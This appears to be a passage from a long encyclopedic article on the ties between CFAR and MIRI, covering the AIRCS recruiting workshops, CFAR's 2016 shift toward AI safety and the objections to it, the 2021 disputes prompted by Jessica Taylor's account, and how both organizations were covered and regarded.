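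CFAR also benefited from AIRCS, because its ordinary workshops adopted lessons that staff had developed for the program. It is less clear how many people MIRI hired through AIRCS. CFAR's impact report came out before the first AIRCS workshop, so its figures do not cover the program.

### Why the workshops stopped

The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, just before the pandemic. In October 2021 Salamon gave MIRI's change of plans as the main reason they had not resumed once vaccines were available. MIRI had sponsored the workshops to hire for particular research programs, which it had since ended. Salamon was still interested in running similar events if other groups would pay for them or lend researchers, but expected them to be less tied to MIRI.

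AIRCS depended on MIRI's hiring needs. CFAR still had the venue and some of the instructors, but without those needs MIRI had little reason to pay.

### Separate work since 2020

MIRI has since moved further from the research for which it once recruited mathematicians and engineers. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. MIRI expanded its communications staff, and by the end of the year it had shifted its focus to public communication and policy (MIRI, 2024). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about the danger of superhuman AI. MIRI's end-of-June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), reports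 six new papers by its technical governance team, a television interview, and an appearance at a summit for chief executives.

CFAR resumed workshops more slowly. It announced four in the Czech Republic for the fall of 2022, which *New CFAR Workshop Pilot Program* (Kingsley, 2025) called experimental. In June 2025 several instructors taught a shorter program at a summer camp, and in September CFAR announced its return after "about five years of hibernation". It also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid implying that it was the only one. According to CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025), the November workshop was its first standard one since 2022. Another followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and CFAR (2026) scheduled a third in the San Francisco Bay Area for September 30 to October 4.

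About two-thirds of the content in the new workshops is older CFAR material. The rest includes ideas from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the architect Christopher Alexander. Participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on income, and CFAR hopes these fees will roughly cover its costs. From 2012 to 2020, by contrast, most of its donations came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help reduce that risk in some other way.

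No joint program appears to be running in 2026. CFAR describes its workshops as a "mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists" and gives MIRI no part in them. According to MIRI's page for AIRCS, more workshops were possible, but none had been planned as of 2023. A revival would have to fit MIRI's new work, which depends much less on finding mathematicians and programmers.

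## What insiders, supporters and outsiders said about the tie

People connected with CFAR and MIRI argued publicly about the relationship in December 2016 and again in October 2021. Most had worked for one of the organizations, attended its programs or given it money, so few were neutral. But they could describe things that don't appear in tax returns or program announcements, such as what the staff thought they were working toward.

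### CFAR's new mission

On December 3, 2016, Anna Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would focus on AI safety. She had co-founded CFAR, sat on MIRI's board, and was about to succeed Julia Galef as CFAR's president. She had reasons to want CFAR to help MIRI's cause, but she would also have to deal with any donors and students who left.

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), Salamon argued that poor "collective epistemology" (how well people reason together about what is true) held AI safety back more than any shortage of supporters did. Making AI safe is a research problem, and she thought nobody yet had opinions about it worth copying. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills to people already working on the problem rather than try to win converts to its own views. It would concentrate on AI researchers and students, people with a serious interest in how thinking works,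 and effective altruists, who try to find ways to do the most good.

The change was smaller in practice than the announcement suggested. Salamon said CFAR would keep running its general workshops and would probably put about as much work into developing them as before. She valued an independent community of people interested in rationality, and CFAR still needed the workshop fees. She compared the change to the Singularity Institute's overhaul under Luke Muehlhauser, so she was using MIRI as a model for how to run an organization.

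On December 12, Salamon answered the first critics in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016). She wrote that CFAR would give students all the information they would want, even if it might lead them to what the staff considered the wrong conclusion. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint and avoid any method that would work less well if students knew about it.

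Galef and Michael Smith, known as Val, had joined CFAR in 2012 to create a cause-neutral organization that would teach people to reason well without steering them toward a particular problem. In the same post, Salamon wrote that she had "goofed this up" with both of them, mostly through lack of planning rather than deviousness. Critch names Galef and Smith among CFAR's four founders, so half of the founders had expected it to stay neutral. Salamon had little to gain from saying this, so it is some of the best evidence of what the founders intended.

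Salamon had trouble putting the mission into words. She added a note that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety", then deleted it after a reader objected to the framing. Readers of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* complained that it was full of jargon, and one asked for a concise version. On Arbital, an online discussion platform, *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) described the new mission as partly focused on AI safety. Salamon replied that she wanted CFAR to pursue rationality "for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and asked for help saying it clearly.

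### The objections

A lawyer who had attended one of the early minicamps made the most detailed case against the change. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff worked and socialized mainly with people who put AI risk first, they would be tempted to develop and teach only the ways of reasoning that supported that priority. They would also miss techniques that people with other interests might invent. And it would be hard to tell whether the training worked, because AI risk has no measure like the average temperature, which people fighting global warming can check.

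The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers alongside general ones, but thought the new mission was exclusively about AI. Salamon's announcement did not go that far, though some of the objection still applied to it. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, later said that CFAR had published no substantially new material in his last year there or, as far as he knew, in the three years after that. He considered this very bad, but said CFAR had not made new material a priority and did not blame the focus on AI.

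Other readers worried about CFAR's image. One had come to a workshop that May partly because CFAR "is separate (or at least pretends to be separate...)" from MIRI, despite the shared staff and offices. This participant doubted much of MIRI's work and was embarrassed to be associated with AI safety. They most feared the reaction "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to Roko's basilisk, a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it. CFAR neither invented nor taught the basilisk, but the participant expected people to ridicule them over it for attending a CFAR workshop.

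The lawyer expected to stop making modest yearly donations. A second donor had already held back over doubts about CFAR's neutrality and now refused to give "even 1 cent". A third planned to keep giving. Someone planning to donate to MIRI asked whether CFAR was now the better choice, so the new mission also put the two organizations in more direct competition for the same donors. The losses can't have been severe, since CFAR's fundraiser a year later brought in $759,829, about $20,000 more than its target, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

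### The case for the change

Andrew Critch, posting as Academian, supported the change wholeheartedly. He thought CFAR had gained a broad perspective from its general work and should now give up some of it for a more direct effect on existential risk. Another supporter argued that people could rely on each other when making plans if they all knew the others were committed to AI safety, and that this would be harder if CFAR kept presenting itself as neutral. This is a reasonable argument for having a committed group, but it doesn't show that the group had to be CFAR.

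The same supporter suggested that anyone who missed having a cause-neutral organization could start one, and guessed that CFAR would try to help. Salamon had said that CFAR was glad to help others run their own training. But when a reader proposed splitting CFAR in two, she guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for a good standalone rationality organization. If she was right, the supporter's suggestion was of little use to the critics. The reader disagreed with her and thought the neutral organization should keep CFAR's name, because the name was worth more there.

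Galef's next project met some of the demand, though it was much narrower than the general teaching the critics wanted to protect. It began under CFAR's auspices to help effective altruists and people in technology and academia work through disagreements, and Salamon said it would not take positions on AI.

### Jessica Taylor's account

The 2021 dispute began with Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Taylor had attended a CFAR workshop and then worked as a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017. She was responding to a former member's account of Leverage Research, another San Francisco Bay Area organization. She argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

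Taylor often wrote "MIRI/CFAR", but many of her specific criticisms concern only one of the two. Her criticisms of MIRI were mainly about secrecy. She wrote that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that discussing it could bring the danger closer.

Taylor's complaints about CFAR were mainly about "debugging", conversations in which one person helps another find and fix unhelpful habits of thought. Salamon did much of the debugging. Taylor described an imbalance of power in who could debug whom, and she had heard that CFAR sometimes mixed debugging with discussions of disputes among its staff.

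She blamed both organizations for a climate in which leaders discouraged people from saying things that could harm either one's "brand". She linked this climate to mental health crises, including her own, but acknowledged that not everyone affected had worked for MIRI or CFAR, which made it hard to hold the organizations responsible. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI, had an obvious interest in defending it, but he believed that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered. He thought she had misunderstood some conversations. For instance, when he talked about what "we" needed to do to make AI safe, he had meant humanity, not MIRI.

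Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued instead that most of the people in crisis had been involved with circles hostile to the two organizations, including one around Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president. He thought the main connection was that these circles recruited from the same social network. Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of his points.

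Readers largely sided with Alexander. In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor reported that her post had fallen from more than 200 points to 61 since his comment, which had reached 382. The votes show that Alexander damaged Taylor's credibility on LessWrong, but they don't establish who was right.

Salamon was more receptive to Taylor's criticism than either man was. She was relieved that Taylor had raised the subject and agreed that CFAR had been "corrupt", in the sense that it had fallen well short of a sincere attempt to improve people's reasoning. Nobody had embezzled money, and she guessed that CFAR was less corrupt than most nonprofits of its size and age. But Salamon said she had told different staff members different stories about how their work would help save the world, and had kept information to herself to have more control over CFAR's plans. Her admission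 was about CFAR and doesn't establish that MIRI had the same problem.

### Sabien's case for telling them apart

In the same discussion, Sabien objected to the label "MIRI/CFAR". By then he had worked at each organization for about three years, so he joined MIRI around 2018, well before its tax returns first list him in 2022. He knew both workplaces firsthand, but his ties to them also gave him reasons to protect them.

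Sabien listed eight real links. The two had a common origin, side-by-side offices and some of the same people, and CFAR had run programs on MIRI's behalf. Most MIRI staff had been to a CFAR workshop, and most had done at least one debugging session with someone from CFAR. Both organizations were concerned about AI risk, and each would help the other if asked. The most CFAR-like person at MIRI also had a lot in common with the most MIRI-like person at CFAR.

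He then listed nine things that people might infer from these links, and said none was even close to true:

- People like Salamon are typical, and the two staffs see themselves as one group.
- The median employees of the two organizations interact frequently.
- The same ideas are current in both places.
- The two coordinate their goals as a rule, and not just when it is convenient.
- A day at work is much the same at either.
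- One person's experience at CFAR is a good guide to someone else's at MIRI, and vice versa.
- The two have the same or compatible internal cultures.
- Someone who has attended one organization's events understands the atmosphere at the other.
- Other people and groups in their communities regard them as essentially the same thing.

Taylor's account of the two cultures supports Sabien, who said that MIRI and CFAR had very different rules about confidential information and expected very different things of their staff. She portrays MIRI as a place where researchers were not supposed to ask about each other's work, and CFAR as one where colleagues examined each other's thoughts and feelings. Sabien's point about staff expectations is weaker, because he had begun by worrying that people didn't realize how distinct the organizations were.

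A MIRI researcher, very likely Scott Garrabrant, mostly agreed but disputed two details. He thought the lunch table between the two offices made it nearly true that typical employees met frequently. He also doubted that the two organizations' retreats were so different, since MIRI's researchers had tried circling, a group practice in which people speak openly about their feelings toward each other, more than once. Sabien answered that most of MIRI's staff were almost never at the table, and that it had not existed during his first two years at CFAR. That would date the table to late 2017 at the earliest, years after the two organizations began sharing an address. He also said that circling made up at most 15 percent of the character of a CFAR retreat, so a few attempts at MIRI did not make the retreats alike.

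Another participant agreed with Sabien but pointed out that Taylor was also describing the community around the two organizations. The organizations had shaped its beliefs but did not control it, and much of her evidence was about people in that community.

### Was CFAR mostly a hiring ground for MIRI?

Elsewhere in the discussion, an outside commenter guessed that CFAR was "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI." Salamon, a leader of CFAR, replied that this had been true for the last few years, apart from an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but was no longer true. Neither said whether the figure referred to money, staff time or programs. Salamon's reply is still strong evidence, because it confirmed a suspicion that had already driven donors away from CFAR.

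One reader couldn't see how CFAR could be a recruiting channel for MIRI and also be completely different from it. Sabien replied that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort had not gone into recruiting for MIRI, although it ran some programs for that purpose and looked out for promising people at its regular workshops. He said that between 2018 and 2020, AIRCS, the workshops for computer scientists, became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Sabien, who was leaving CFAR as AIRCS grew, invited others to correct him, but his dates fit Salamon's answer.

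Both statements can be true. A recruitment agency can do most of its work for one client without sharing that client's culture, and its staff may know little about what the client's employees do.

But the estimate counts against Sabien's claim that the two coordinated only when it was convenient. If more than half of CFAR's work went into finding people for MIRI, the organizations shared a plan, at least for hiring, for about two years. Salamon also said that CFAR would now choose its own path more, which implies that MIRI's needs had partly determined its work until then. The two may also have been considering a move together. In October 2020, after a MIRI employee wrote that MIRI might leave the Bay Area, CFAR instructor Adam Scholl said that CFAR "mostly feels similarly", though the staff had not discussed details.

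### Press coverage and reputation

The New York Times linked CFAR to MIRI's cause in January 2016, before CFAR announced its new focus. The subtitle of Jennifer Kahn's profile, "The Happiness Code", presented CFAR's workshops as a new approach to self-improvement, but the article traced them back to MIRI's concern with AI risk. Someone who knew CFAR only from this profile could already have seen it as an offshoot of the AI-risk movement. A Vice profile that May emphasized the teaching, with a headline about a workshop that "Teaches People to Think More Like Computers".

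CFAR's reputation also suffered for reasons unrelated to its tie to MIRI. In September 2018 CFAR disbanded a volunteer council that handled disputes among its alumni, because the council had made poor decisions about allegations against a community member. CFAR's executive director apologized, and CFAR did not hold a fundraiser that year. It was short of money the following spring. The Long-Term Future Fund, which draws on donations from effective altruists, gave it $150,000 at that time.

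On November 15, 2019, four people in Guy Fawkes masks protested at a camp in northern California where CFAR was holding an alumni reunion. They handed out pamphlets that, according to Taylor, criticized both MIRI and CFAR. Police sent SWAT teams, closed miles of highway and arrested the four. The protesters were a blogger known as Ziz and three associates, and by 2021 Alexander was calling Ziz's circle "the Zizians".

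Taylor first heard that someone close to CFAR had told the police the protesters had a gun, which they did not. She later wrote that the camp's administrators had made the call, though a CFAR executive had contacted the police about the group before. The four still faced possible prison sentences when she wrote about the protest in 2021.

Pete Michaud, a former executive director of CFAR, publicly defended Salamon that December against what he called "untrue and ungrounded accusations". He was her friend and former colleague, so his defense isn't conclusive, but the arrests and pamphlets don't show that the accusations were true.

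The two organizations' reputations were still linked in 2025, when critics and supporters discussed on LessWrong whether anyone had examined what went wrong. One participant mentioned a postmortem meeting on CFAR, which people had discussed at length in person but, as far as the participant could recall, had not written up online. Ben Hoffman, a longtime critic and once a guest instructor at a CFAR workshop, said an attendee had told him he wasn't invited because he was "not a STEM person". Hoffman has a master's degree in mathematics and statistics. The participant, who had no part in choosing the guests, assumed the reason was that Hoffman had never worked at CFAR. Hoffman replied that some attendees hadn't either.

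Hoffman considered any time spent on discussions that led to no visible improvement wasted, and the participant thought this was fair. But Hoffman judged a meeting about CFAR by a MIRI project, citing the uniformly positive things he had heard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book as evidence that little had changed.

Another participant thought a postmortem suited CFAR better than MIRI, because MIRI had taken on a hard scientific problem with a deadline it did not control, while CFAR had no such deadline for developing its teaching. When someone asked Hoffman which failures he blamed on either organization, he cited the founding of OpenAI and funding for AI safety professionals. Both complaints are about the wider movement that Yudkowsky helped to popularize, not about how well CFAR taught people to reason.
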